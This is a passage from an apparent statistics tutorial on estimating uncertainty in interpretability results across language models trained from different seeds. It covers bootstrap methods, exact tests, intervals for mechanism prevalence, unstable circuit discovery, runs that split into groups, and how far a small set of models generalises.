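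Some baselines are a single number, such as human accuracy or the score of one published model. The Multi-Bootstrap then gives an interval for the recipe with several models, and the paper reports where the baseline falls relative to that interval. For example, BERTs retrained for two million steps beat the original BERT on a question-answering benchmark by 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points (95% interval). But there is only one original BERT, so the interval doesn't account for how much its score would change with another seed. The result shows that the new recipe does better on average than that one model, but it is weaker evidence that the new recipe beats the original recipe.

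If a study fine-tunes each pretrained model several times, the method averages over those fine-tuning runs in every resample instead of resampling them.

### What the theorem requires

Sellam and colleagues prove that the Multi-Bootstrap works in large samples. As the numbers of models and test examples grow without limit in a fixed proportion, the errors of the resampled averages approach the same normal distribution as the true error of the estimate. The proof requires results with finite variance and a score that is an average over examples, such as accuracy. The researchers conjecture that the theorem also covers scores that behave like averages in large samples.

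The proof separates the error into a model part, an example part and an interaction. The interaction shrinks faster than the other two, so it disappears from the limit. That leaves a sum of two ordinary averages, for which the bootstrap is known to work.

A study with five models and 10,000 prompts doesn't meet the condition, because the number of models has to be large too. The paper also doesn't prove how fast the approximation improves, so we can't tell from the theorem whether 10 or 25 models are enough.

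With few models, the method makes two errors with opposite effects on the standard error. Like any bootstrap over models, it shrinks the model term by a factor of (n_s − 1)/n_s. It also counts the interaction about three times, because the interaction adds noise to both the model averages and the prompt averages and is also counted on its own. For the five invented models with 200 shared prompts, these errors almost cancel, and the bootstrap standard error is the correct 0.043. With 2,000 shared prompts, the interaction term is smaller, so overcounting it offsets less of the first error, and the method gives 0.033 instead of 0.036. In both cases, percentile intervals use too small a multiplier for five models.

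### Gender bias in 25 BERT models

Sellam and colleagues used the method to study gender bias in systems they built on BERT to identify which person a pronoun refers to. They tested the systems on sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score is the correlation between how strongly a system links each occupation with one gender and the actual share of women and men in that occupation in US labour statistics. A score of zero means the system's gender associations are uncorrelated with those shares.

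The intervention was to train on sentences with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. In one version, the team trained each of the 25 existing models on such sentences for another 50,000 steps, which gives 25 pairs. In another, the team trained 25 new models on them from scratch, so those models have no counterparts among the existing models. The team trained five pronoun systems for every BERT model.

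The extra training lowered the average bias score by 0.162, from 0.423 to 0.261 (P = 0.001, paired Multi-Bootstrap). Accuracy barely changed, from 0.626 to 0.623 (P = 0.210). Each one-sided P-value is the share of 1,000 resamples in which the difference had the opposite sign, so 0.001 corresponds to a single resample.

A study with one model per recipe could easily have got this wrong. The original models' scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the pretraining seed. In a follow-up with 25 pronoun systems per model, two of the original models, both trained with the same recipe, averaged 0.368 and 0.571. That difference of 0.203 is larger than the average effect of the intervention. Most of the variation came from pretraining, not the pronoun systems. The models' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.11, while the averages of random groups of five systems, drawn without regard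 to their model, would have a standard deviation of 0.05.

The unpaired comparison asked whether training from scratch on the altered sentences reduces bias further than the extra training does. The average score was 0.192 for the new models and 0.256 for the others, and the P-value depends heavily on what the bootstrap resamples:

| What the bootstrap resamples | P-value (one-sided) |
|---|---|
| Models only | 0.005 |
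| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Models and occupations | 0.132 |

Resampling only the models would have indicated a clear benefit. But that analysis only addresses whether new models would show the same difference on these 60 occupations. The difference could well disappear with other occupations.

If the resampled differences are roughly normal, the P-values also show which source matters more. They imply standard errors of about 0.027 from models alone, 0.041 from occupations alone and 0.057 from both. Doubling the number of models in each group would lower the 0.057 only to about 0.054, so more occupations would have been a better investment than more BERTs. This is the opposite of the situation with the five invented models, and it comes from having 25 models per group but only 60 test items. (The bias score is a correlation and not an average over examples, so this case study relies on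 the conjecture and not on the theorem itself.)

### Exact tests for small groups

The same paper applies the paired method to only five models. It compares BERT after one million and two million training steps on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy rose from 0.837 to 0.844, with P < 0.001. Five models can't support such a small P-value for a claim about new training runs. If all five differences have the same sign, resampling the models can't reverse it, and only resampling the examples can.

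An exact test for pairs avoids the large-sample approximation by *flipping signs*. If the change in recipe has no effect, each of the five differences is as likely to be positive as negative. The P-value is the share of the 32 possible sign patterns whose mean difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one. In the invented example, all five differences are negative, which gives the smallest possible two-sided P-value, 2/32 = 0.0625. The wild cluster bootstrap has the same limit with five models. A one-sided test can give a P-value as low as 1/32, or about 0.031, but the team has to choose the direction before seeing the results.

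For unpaired models, the exact test is the permutation test mentioned earlier, which reassigns the recipe labels among the models. If both recipes produce the same distribution of effects, every division of the models into two groups of the original sizes is equally likely. With three models per recipe there are only 20 divisions, so the smallest possible two-sided P-value is 0.10. With five per recipe there are 252, and the minimum is about 0.008.

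| Models per recipe | Smallest two-sided P, paired (sign flipping) | Smallest two-sided P, unpaired (relabelling) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.0002 |

An unpaired design isn't more sensitive just because its minimum P-value is smaller. If the ten invented effects came from unrelated models, 64 of the 252 divisions would give a difference at least as large as the observed one, so the P-value would be 0.25. The unpaired test can reach 0.008 only if every model from one recipe has a larger effect than every model from the other, and these two sets of effects overlap a lot.

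Sign flipping assumes that the pairs are independent and that, without an effect, the differences are symmetric around zero. Symmetry follows if the two recipes are interchangeable within each pair. Symmetry can fail if the average difference is zero but a few models change a lot in one direction.

Relabelling assumes that all the models are independent and that, if there is no effect, the two recipes produce the same distribution, not just the same mean. If one recipe's models vary more, the test can reject too often even when the means are equal, particularly if the groups differ in size.

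The t test on the five paired differences gives P = 0.0006, about a hundred times smaller than the exact test. Nearly all of that gap comes from assuming that the differences are normally distributed, which five pairs can't confirm. Inverting the sign-flipping test, by keeping every value of the effect that it doesn't reject, gives a 93.75% interval from the smallest to the largest difference, [−0.09, −0.05]. The t interval is almost the same. A team that needs an exact two-sided P value below 0.05 has to train a sixth pair.

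Both exact tests use one number per model or pair. If all models share the same prompts, the P-value applies only to those prompts. If each pair, or each model in an unpaired study, gets its own random sample of prompts, each number includes the noise from sampling prompts, so the tests account for that noise too.

### Circuits that change with the prompts and settings

So far, the measurement within each model has been a fixed calculation. But many interpretability tools involve choices, and a different choice can change the result for the same model.

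Automatic circuit discovery is a well-studied case. A typical method scores each connection between two components by how much the output changes when the connection carries activations from an altered prompt. It averages the scores over many prompts, and the connections with the highest averages form the circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied how stable these circuits are in GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters.

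They drew 100 resamples of the prompts for each task and reran the whole method on each one. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in at least one. It averaged 0.561 across models and tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections. The overlap was higher with newly generated prompts (0.790) and with paraphrases (0.799), which is surprising because new prompts add their own sampling noise.

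Part of the instability comes from the scores themselves. When Méloux and colleagues computed the scores exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was still about half its mean. With an approximation that most studies use to save compute, it often exceeded the mean. Because only the top-scoring connections are kept, small changes in the average scores can then move connections into or out of the circuit.

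The settings mattered even more than the prompts. Across seven configurations of the method on one Llama model, the lowest overlaps with a typical circuit, the "median circuit", were 0.086 on a task about comparing years and 0.071 on a task about identifying a person in a sentence. These circuits are so small that a single connection can change the overlap a lot. From the reported sizes, 0.071 corresponds to one shared connection out of 14, and 0.086 to three out of 35. Still, the two circuits with an overlap of 0.086 were about equally good, each disagreeing with the full model on roughly a fifth of the prompts.

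Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that some of this variation may be noise that better methods could remove. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is at least 0.8.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, respond to these findings by treating three kinds of variation separately. They use a better scoring rule to reduce the variation from resampling prompts. The usual method moves the input from the altered prompt to the original one in small steps and averages the gradients with equal weights. Their rule weights each gradient by how much the activation changes in that step. They took four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. The circuits overlapped at least as much as with the older rule, and often more, using a similar amount of compute.

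They consider variation between prompts in how well a circuit reproduces the model mostly harmless. The error for a single prompt could reach 20 or more, where zero is perfect. Such large errors usually occurred when the full model's own effect was near zero, because the error is divided by that effect.

Rephrasing is harder to deal with. Wu and colleagues generated prompts for the same task from different sentence templates and found that the models used different circuits for different templates. On a subject-verb agreement task in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups barely overlapped. Better scoring can't remove this difference, because the difference is in the model itself.

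Shared templates affect the prompt term of a crossed design. If 1,000 prompts come from six templates and the effect depends on the template, the effective number of independent prompts for a claim about the task in general is closer to six than 1,000. The bootstrap should then draw templates with all their prompts, as it draws base models with all their fine-tunes.

### Tools with their own random seeds

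Other tools involve random choices. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, cite earlier work in which autoencoders that differed only in their random seed learned different features from the same model. Retraining the autoencoder with a different seed could therefore change a count of the features that respond to some topic.

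Many features do recur across dictionaries, however. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders of many sizes on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had about 131,000 entries. Between dictionaries trained on different text collections, 26% to 59% of features matched. Their explanation is that a small dictionary captures the most common features in its training text and a larger one adds rarer ones. These experiments vary the size and the data rather than the seed alone, but they suggest that a per-model effect based on common features should be more repeatable than one based on rare features.

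Controls can be random too. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* compares removing selected heads with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. The task is to continue a repeated pattern, and the intact Pythia 1B model has an accuracy of 4.05%. The paper first used a single random set of heads as the control, and removing that set raised accuracy to 36.05%. Taken at face value, this would mean that ordinary heads strongly suppress the ability.

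Eight more random draws averaged 8.02%, ranging from 0.65% to 28.30%, and the first draw was higher than all of them. In another model, OLMo 1B, the first draw gave 0.90% and eight more averaged 1.12%, so one draw would have been enough. Finding this out required the extra draws, which need no training and little compute.

### Why repeating the tool does not add models

Running a tool several times on each model estimates each model's effect more precisely but doesn't add models. If σ²_T is the variance between runs of the tool on the same model, and a team averages r independent runs for each of n_s models, the tool adds σ²_T/(n_s × r) to the variance of the mean, and increasing r shrinks only this term.

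Suppose the tool adds a variance of 0.002 to each of the five invented effects, with separate prompts. The standard error is then 0.043 with one run per model and 0.039 with ten. More runs can't reduce it below 0.038, its value without noise from the tool. Treating the 50 runs as 50 models would give 0.014, nearly three times too small. The bootstrap should average the runs within each model and then draw models, as the Multi-Bootstrap does with fine-tuning runs.

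When a setting is the same for every model, it is better to report the result separately for each reasonable choice of that setting. If one ablation method exaggerates the damage, it does so in all five models, so neither the spread across models nor repeated runs will show the error. Including settings in the bootstrap also makes little sense, because they aren't random draws from a population.

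If the tool uses the prompts to choose what it measures, such as the head that matters most, the bootstrap has to repeat that choice for each resample of prompts. Choosing the head with the largest damage and measuring that damage on the same prompts exaggerates the effect, because the choice favours heads that happened to look important on those prompts. Using separate prompts for the choice and the measurement avoids this bias.

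A small set of models can be easy to overlook when a study reports a very large number of measurements. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) carried out 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations to test detectors for an error in which an intervention produces the expected answer through a pathway that the model never normally uses. They planted such pathways in four published models, so they knew what the detectors should find each time. They used three seeds for each of the larger models, but these seeds varied the experiment, not the models' training.

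In the hardest version of the test, where each neuron stayed within its normal range, the best detector for this case scored between 0.73 and 0.85 on the two Pythia models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On sentences about gender, it scored 0.57 on GPT-2 small and 0.48 on Qwen2.5-7B. The million interventions allow detailed measurement of performance on each of these models, but the sample size for predicting how well the detector would work on a fifth model is only four, or three if the two Pythia models count as one family.

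## When training runs fail or reach different solutions

An average summarizes a set of models well when their effects cluster around one value, but training runs sometimes split into distinct groups. Suppose the invented model that lost 0.52 had lost nothing, so that the five effects are 0.00, 0.30, 0.34, 0.40 and 0.44. Their mean is 0.296, with a 95% t interval of [0.08, 0.51].

That interval runs from "the head hardly matters" to "half the accuracy depends on it", although four of the five models agree quite closely. The mean is really a product of two numbers, the share of models in which the head matters and the average effect in those models:

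0.296 = 0.80 × 0.37

About 90% of the variance among the five effects comes from the difference between the model with an effect of 0.00 and the other four. That model is absent from 1,024 of the 3,125 possible bootstrap resamples (33%), appears once in 41%, and appears at least twice in 26%, so the resample means cluster around 0.37, 0.30, 0.22 and lower values. The percentile interval, [0.14, 0.40], therefore mostly reflects how often the bootstrap drew that model.

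An effect of zero can also have several causes. The training run may have failed, the model may do the task without a previous-token head, or a component the team didn't examine may perform the same function. The team can't distinguish these cases from the five numbers alone.

### Runs that fall into groups

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, only one of which could handle the longer numbers. As the networks became wider or deeper, the most common accuracy jumped, but the mean rose more smoothly. A study with one or a few runs per size would probably get results near the most common accuracy and report a sudden jump.

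They measured the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy separately from the mean accuracy of those runs. Both changed gradually, apart from a jump between two and three layers. In a second task, counting, the overall mean fell over some ranges of model size because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though the mean of the successful runs kept rising.

All-or-nothing scoring could create such groups artificially, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous error score, and the runs still clustered. They found the same pattern in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and output layer 80 times, and after each reset they continued training on text that was 10% multiple-choice questions. Some of the resulting models scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the required format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing.

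For these 80 models, a test for more than one peak gave P < 0.001. This was Hartigan's dip test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the closest single-peaked one. With five models such a test has very little power, and a plot of the individual effects is about as much as a team can do. (The 80 models also share all their other pretrained weights, so they show what can happen from one starting point, not across independent pretraining runs.)

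Those results concern performance, but the 270 networks that Li and colleagues trained on parenthesis strings also fall into groups by behaviour and internal structure. The training strings fitted two rules equally well, so a network could learn either to compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses or to check that they were properly nested. Li and colleagues tested the networks on strings with equal counts but bad nesting, and scored their answers by the nesting rule.

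Of 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small), 18 classified these new strings by their first symbol alone, which gives about 55% accuracy. The others mostly counted, which gives about 0%. The average accuracy across all 30 is roughly 33%, which doesn't describe any network in either group.

Averaging the effect of an ablation can be even more misleading, because the effect can have opposite signs in different networks. Some of the deeper networks had heads that attended to the places where a string had closed more parentheses than it had opened. Others had heads that attended either to those places or to all the others, depending on how the string ended. When Li and colleagues replaced every attention pattern with uniform attention, accuracy on the new strings fell in networks with the first type of head and rose in networks with the second. A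 mean over both groups could be close to zero even if the ablation changed accuracy a lot in every network.

### When every model shows the mechanism

Many interpretability results are yes-or-no findings, such as whether a model contains a particular circuit. Biderman and colleagues note that researchers who identify a circuit in GPT-2 small typically don't know whether it exists in a model trained from another seed. For a yes-or-no finding, the natural per-model effect is 1 if the mechanism is present and 0 if it is absent. The mean of these values is the *prevalence*, the share of models with the mechanism.

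If all five trained models have the mechanism, every bootstrap resample contains only models that have it, so the interval for the proportion runs from 100% to 100%. This happens however few models there are. The t interval also has zero width.

An exact interval avoids this by asking which prevalences could plausibly have produced the data. If the true prevalence is p, the probability that n independent runs all show the mechanism is pⁿ. The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is the p that makes this probability 2.5%:

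p_low = 0.025^(1/n)

| Models, all showing the mechanism | Lower end of the 95% interval | Chance of missing a solution that one run in ten reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 90% |
| 4 | 40% | 66% |
| 5 | 48% | 59% |
| 9 | 66% | 39% |
| 25 | 86% | 7% |
| 50 | 93% | 0.5% |

Finding a mechanism in five out of five trained models is compatible with only about half of all training runs producing it. A circuit found in a single model shows that the training recipe can produce it, but almost nothing about how often it does.

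The last column is 0.9ⁿ. A team needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-ten solution at least once, and 59 runs for a one-in-twenty solution.

This is the *Clopper-Pearson interval*, and it also works for mixed results. If x of n models have the mechanism, the lower end is the 2.5% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1, and the upper end is the 97.5% quantile of one with parameters x + 1 and n − x. For four models out of five, the interval runs from 28% to 99.5%. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025), which uses the interval for win rates, notes that the guaranteed coverage makes it conservative, particularly for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1.

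*Confidence-based Reasoning in Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2011) also describes a one-sided version, which puts the whole 5% on one side. This raises the lower bounds for 5, 9 and 25 models to 55%, 72% and 89%. A one-sided bound suits a team that only wants to know how rare the mechanism might be, but they should choose it in advance.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* uses simulations to compare these intervals with the bootstrap for classifier scores. The percentile bootstrap's coverage was too low and erratic, particularly at high proportions, while the Clopper-Pearson interval always covered at least 95% of the time. Adding one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling fixed the bootstrap's coverage. If all five of five models succeed, this means resampling from six ones and one zero, which gives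 an interval from 57% to 100%. A plain proportion doesn't need this correction, but the correction can help with scores whose intervals have no exact formula.

All five invented models had a clear effect, but under the exact bound, as many as 52% of the models from the recipe could have none. If the average effect in the rest is 0.40, θ could be as low as 0.48 × 0.40 = 0.19. The original t interval, [0.293, 0.507], excludes this value because it assumes normally distributed effects.

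### What agreement across all models is worth

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compares a two-layer, three-million-parameter language model from earlier work with three more models that differ from it in initial weights and data order. For each model, they drew a map in which two tokens lie close together if the 16 attention heads are involved in predicting them in similar ways. The same kinds of token, such as numbers or the ends of words, tended to occupy the same regions in all four maps, which Wang and colleagues describe as a high degree of universality.

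The similarity could well be real and common, and a detailed map that recurs in four runs is more convincing than four matching yes-or-no answers. But four runs are still too few to show how common it is. If each map counts as a "yes", the lower bound on its prevalence is only 40%, and if one run in ten reached a different solution, a set of four would miss it about two times out of three.

Agreement between models can also depend on the threshold researchers choose. He and colleagues measured circuit size in five models that share the GPT-2 small architecture and differ only in seed, using a task that requires completing a sentence with the right person's name. At one threshold for success, the smallest sufficient circuit had two heads in all five models. At a stricter threshold of 95%, some of the models needed three. In one language model, the circuit size at the stricter threshold went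 from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed the same. The finding that all five models have a two-head circuit therefore depends on the threshold as well as the training recipe.

A small study can also miss a rare solution, such as the four-unit circuit that appeared in only one of the 30 recurrent networks. The exact interval for its prevalence is 0.1% to 17%. If it occurs in one run out of 30, a study with five networks would miss it 84% of the time.

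Trained models can also agree because they share an architecture. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) used *activation patching*, which copies activations from a run on a correct input into a run on a corrupted one and measures how much of the correct output returns. Copying the state after the second of two attention layers restored 100% of the correct output, with a standard deviation of zero. They point out that the architecture guarantees this, because all the remaining computation at that position depends only on the copied state. The result would be the same for any number of seeds, so it can't be used to estimate how often training produces the mechanism.

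### A seed with a different circuit

Sharma and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to predict strings of nested brackets with 20 or more bracket types. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open. In their main models, the second layer's head attended almost entirely to that bracket. Blocking this connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs of brackets by 0.967 ± 0.009, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 0.014 ± 0.002.

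The ± 0.009 matches the standard deviation across four harder versions of the task, with one model per version, so it does not measure variation across seeds. When the team trained models with more seeds, one reached comparable accuracy but relied on the first layer's head instead of the second's. The paper does not establish how unusual that solution is.

Something similar happened in a second task, in which four models had to match a verb to its subject. All four were more than 99% accurate. Blocking the connection from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced three of them to chance accuracy. In the fourth, some of the information passed through the first layer, so accuracy fell to chance only when the connection was blocked in both layers. With one such model in four, the exact confidence interval for the prevalence of this variant is 0.6% to 81%.

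If the per-model effect were the accuracy lost when the second layer's connection is blocked, the fourth model would appear to lack the mechanism. Measuring the accuracy lost when the connection is blocked in every layer would instead put all four models in one group. Before reporting two groups, a team should therefore check whether it has measured the same mechanism in every model or only the same location. Both measures can be worth reporting, because a tool that monitors the second layer would fail on the fourth model even though that model has the mechanism.

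### Seventy-nine models with the same accuracy

A larger population makes it easier to see how the groups relate to the models' internals. Besides the parenthesis networks, Li and colleagues studied 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. Each had six layers and about 19 million parameters. They differed essentially only in their seeds, and all reached perfect accuracy on held-out examples of the kind they had trained on.

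Two rules fit those examples equally well. A model can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front of the sentence. The rules give different results for a sentence such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." The first rule moves "doesn't" and produces an ungrammatical question, while the second moves "does". On sentences of this type, the 79 models split into a group that mostly followed the first rule and a group that mostly followed the second.

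Li and colleagues then looked for an internal sign of the second rule using only the familiar kind of sentence. They searched the first three layers for a head that, just before the question begins, gives the main clause's auxiliary more than 20% of its attention in at least 80% of the examples. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head (75%, with an exact interval of 64% to 84%).

As a predictor of the main-clause rule, the head had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. That is, 76% of the models with the head followed the rule, and 85% of the models that followed the rule had the head. These figures imply the following counts:

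| | Main-clause rule | First-auxiliary rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head present | 45 | 14 | 59 |
| Head absent | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 53 | 26 | 79 |

Of the models with the head, 76% follow the main-clause rule, compared with 40% of those without it. Predicting a model's rule from the head is right for 57 models (72%), but always guessing "main clause" is right for 53 (67%). On models left out when fitting the predictor, the probability of ranking a random model that follows the main-clause rule above a random one that doesn't was 0.76, where guessing would give 0.5. This measure doesn't depend on how common each rule is.

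Ablating the heads had almost no effect on the tendency to follow the main-clause rule. In the 59 models that had them, replacing their attention patterns with the average pattern changed this tendency by +0.002 on average (95% interval −0.004 to +0.009), and replacing the patterns with uniform attention changed it by −0.007 (−0.020 to +0.004). So having the heads helps to predict which group a model belongs to, but there is no sign that they cause the behaviour.

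All 59 models also kept their perfect accuracy on familiar sentences. This puts the exact lower confidence bound at 94% for the share of models that would do so, among those from this recipe that have such a head. A study of five models could not have established much of this. If 67% of runs follow the main-clause rule, all five would follow it about 14% of the time, and the study would miss the other group.

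### What happens when failed runs are left out

Sometimes a model is an outlier because it trained poorly. *Through the Looking Glass* describes eight training runs of the GPT-2 small architecture with different initial weights and data order. Five converged to a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5.

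The study is about *legibility*, meaning how well a person can read what a component does. One of its scores measures how well a unit's weights identify the eight inputs that drive it most consistently:

| Runs | Legibility scores (%) | Mean | 95% t interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five converged | 33.6, 34.6, 35.4, 35.5, 38.4 | 35.5 | 33.3 to 37.7 |
| All eight | the above, and 40.7, 48.7, 49.2 | 39.5 | 34.3 to 44.7 |

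Every failed run looks more legible than every successful one. *Through the Looking Glass* attributes this to a partial collapse of the failed models' internal representations. Their early layers used the equivalent of 30 to 46 independent directions, compared with 98 to 107 in the converged models. A unit's inputs are easier to predict when they vary in fewer directions. Including even one failed run would have shrunk the paper's reported legibility gap by about a third.

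The exclusion is defensible because it was based only on model quality, using a criterion set before anyone computed a legibility score. The gap in perplexity was also wide enough that the exact cutoff didn't matter. The paper reports the results of all eight runs, so readers can check the effect of the exclusion.

Excluding runs still changes the claim, because the interval from 33.3 to 37.7 then applies only to models from this recipe that converge. Five of the eight runs converged, so the convergence rate could be anywhere from 24% to 91%. Someone who plans to train one more model needs to know that range too.

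Choosing which seeds to keep after seeing the interpretability result is much worse. Suppose effects are normally distributed and a team always drops the lowest of five as a "failed" run. On average, this raises the mean by 0.29 population standard deviations, or about two thirds of the true standard error with five models. The remaining effects also vary less, so the interval is too narrow. In the modified example, dropping the 0.00 model gives a mean of 0.37 and an interval of [0.27, 0.47]. This is fine if the model failed a quality test that the team set before seeing the result, but not if the team dropped it only because its effect was zero.

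A model that converges can still behave oddly. In one of the five converged seeds, four attention channels wrote almost the same large values at every position in the text. This distorted a count of the components behind a prediction, which came out at only one or two. Subtracting each component's constant output raised the count to 94. The study kept the seed, explained the problem and repeated the affected comparison with the correction, and its conclusions did not change. Correcting the measurement for all the models was better than dropping the one that revealed the problem.

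### Reporting runs that differ in kind

A team can deal with failures and multiple solutions in four steps:

1. Before measuring the effect, write down what counts as a converged run, using only quality on the training task. Also define how to assign a model to a solution, preferably with a different measurement from the effect itself.
2. Report every run, including the failures, with its quality and its effect.
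3. Estimate the share of runs that converge and the share that reach each solution, with exact intervals.
4. Estimate the average effect within each group, using a t interval or another interval suited to its size.

The separate measurement in step 1 matters because any list of numbers can be split into a high half and a low half, and each half will look more uniform than the whole. Li and colleagues grouped their models by behaviour on new sentences and looked for the heads using familiar sentences. When they varied both thresholds for recognising a head, the models with the head still followed the main-clause rule more often on average.

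In the modified example, suppose the 0.00 model converged normally but a test on separate prompts shows that it uses no previous-token head. The team would report that four of five models use such a head (exact interval 28% to 99.5%) and that the average effect of removing it from those four is 0.37 (t interval 0.27 to 0.47). They would report the fifth model's result individually, since an interval can't be calculated from one model. The overall mean of 0.296 is still the right estimate of θ for someone who needs the expected effect in a randomly chosen run, but it should appear next to the two numbers it is calculated from, the four-of-five proportion and the 0.37 average.

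Comparisons between recipes also need both numbers. A change to a recipe might raise the average effect by strengthening the mechanism in every model or by making more runs develop it. A team that compares only the runs that converged can also miss that one recipe fails more often. Such a difference is hard to detect in a small zoo, however. Even with three failures in eight runs of one recipe and none in eight of another, the exact relabelling test gives a two-sided P-value of 0.20.

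## How far a result from a small zoo reaches

The 95% t interval for the five invented models, [0.29, 0.51], applies only to new runs of the same recipe. The models all share the same architecture, training data and size, so the interval can't show how the effect would change with any of these, even if the team trained more seeds.

Even within the recipe, this interval is for the average, and predicting a sixth model requires a much wider one.

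### Predicting the next model

A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain the effect in one new model from the same recipe. Two errors separate that effect from the zoo's mean. The new model differs from θ because of its own seed, with variance σ², and the mean differs from θ because the zoo is small, with variance σ²/n. The two errors are independent, so their variances add up to σ²(1 + 1/n). For normally distributed effects, the interval is

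x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

with the same t quantile as the interval for the mean. For the five invented models this gives

0.40 ± 2.776 × 0.086 × 1.095 = [0.14, 0.66]

The prediction interval is always √(n + 1) times as wide as the t interval for the mean, or about 2.4 times with five models. In units of the sample standard deviation s, the two intervals extend this far to each side:

| Models | Interval for the average | Prediction interval |
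|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 4.97 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 3.04 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 2.37 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 2.14 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 2.03 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.96 |

Beyond about ten models, more training runs still pin down the average but hardly improve the prediction, because the variation between seeds remains.

Quantiles of the resample means can't replace the prediction interval, because averaging five draws cancels most of the variation between single models. The prediction interval formula also depends more heavily on the normal distribution than the t interval does. Averaging several models brings their mean closer to normal, but the prediction interval is for a single new model, where nothing is averaged.

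Without that assumption, a team can use the range of effects in the zoo to predict the effect in a new model. If effects vary continuously and the runs are independent, the new model is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, so its effect falls between the lowest and highest existing values with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). That probability is only 67% for five models, and a team would need 39 models for it to reach 95%.

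A prediction interval also applies only to runs like those used to compute it. The five converged runs in *Through the Looking Glass* give a prediction interval of 30.1% to 40.9% for the legibility score, but two of the three failed runs scored far above it.

### From seeds to recipes

Researchers usually hope that a mechanism also appears under other recipes. Suppose a team trains K recipes with n runs each, and the average effect varies between recipes with variance σ²_R. For a claim about the whole family of recipes, the variance of the overall mean is

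σ²_R/K + σ²_S/(K × n)

where σ²_S is the variance between seeds within a recipe. With a single recipe, K is 1, so the full σ²_R remains.

If recipes in the family had a standard deviation of 0.15 (invented, like the rest of this example), different ways of spending the compute would give these standard errors:

| Design | Training runs | Standard error for the family's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 recipe, 5 seeds | 5 | 0.155 |
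| 5 recipes, 1 seed each | 5 | 0.077 |
| 5 recipes, 5 seeds each | 25 | 0.069 |
| 25 recipes, 1 seed each | 25 | 0.035 |

The team with one recipe would compute a standard error of 0.038 from the spread of its five runs, which is a quarter of the correct value for this wider claim. An interval for the family's average uses the number of recipes, K, in place of n, and a t quantile with K − 1 degrees of freedom. One run per recipe is then the most efficient design, but a team needs a second seed for at least some recipes to separate variation between recipes from variation between seeds.

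Sampling recipes is harder than sampling seeds. A random number generator can supply seeds, but researchers choose recipes for reasons such as convenience or past success. A team can get closer to a random sample by writing down ranges for settings such as depth, learning rate and data mix, and drawing each recipe at random from them. The claim then covers only recipes within those ranges.

Model size needs separate treatment because researchers often want to apply their results to models larger than any they trained. Bootstrap resamples contain only the trained models, so a claim about larger ones depends on a trend across sizes and on the assumption that the trend continues.

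### In what respect two models agree

A general claim also has to specify what should recur from one model to the next. Trott starts from a distinction between research that describes individual cases and research that looks for general laws. He argues that interpretability mostly aims at general laws but has no agreed account of what a representative sample of language models would be. He defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and proposes five respects in which mechanisms in two instances can correspond. For previous-token heads, the corresponding claims could be:

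| Respect | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Function | Every model has a head that does this job |
| Development | The head appears after a similar amount of training |
| Position | The head sits at a similar depth in the network |
| Relation | The head supplies information to the same kind of later head |
| Configuration | The head's weights lie in a similar region of the space of possible weights |

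Trott considers shared function the only strict requirement for saying that two circuits do the same thing. Agreement in the other respects adds information and may strengthen confidence that the circuits match.

Trott's best example is the induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. He says induction heads match across models in function, timing, relative position and relation to other heads, but he knows of no study of their configuration.

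Each property compared across models, such as function or development, needs its own per-model number and its own interval. The accuracy lost in an ablation measures function, while the training step at which an attention head appears measures development. A narrow interval for one doesn't imply a narrow interval for the other.

### Timing recurs more than position

Trott tested development and position on previous-token heads in the 36 Pythia models mentioned earlier, nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. He ran English stories through 16 saved checkpoints of each model and scored every head by the average share of attention it gave to the token just before the current one. For a sentence of T tokens, the score is

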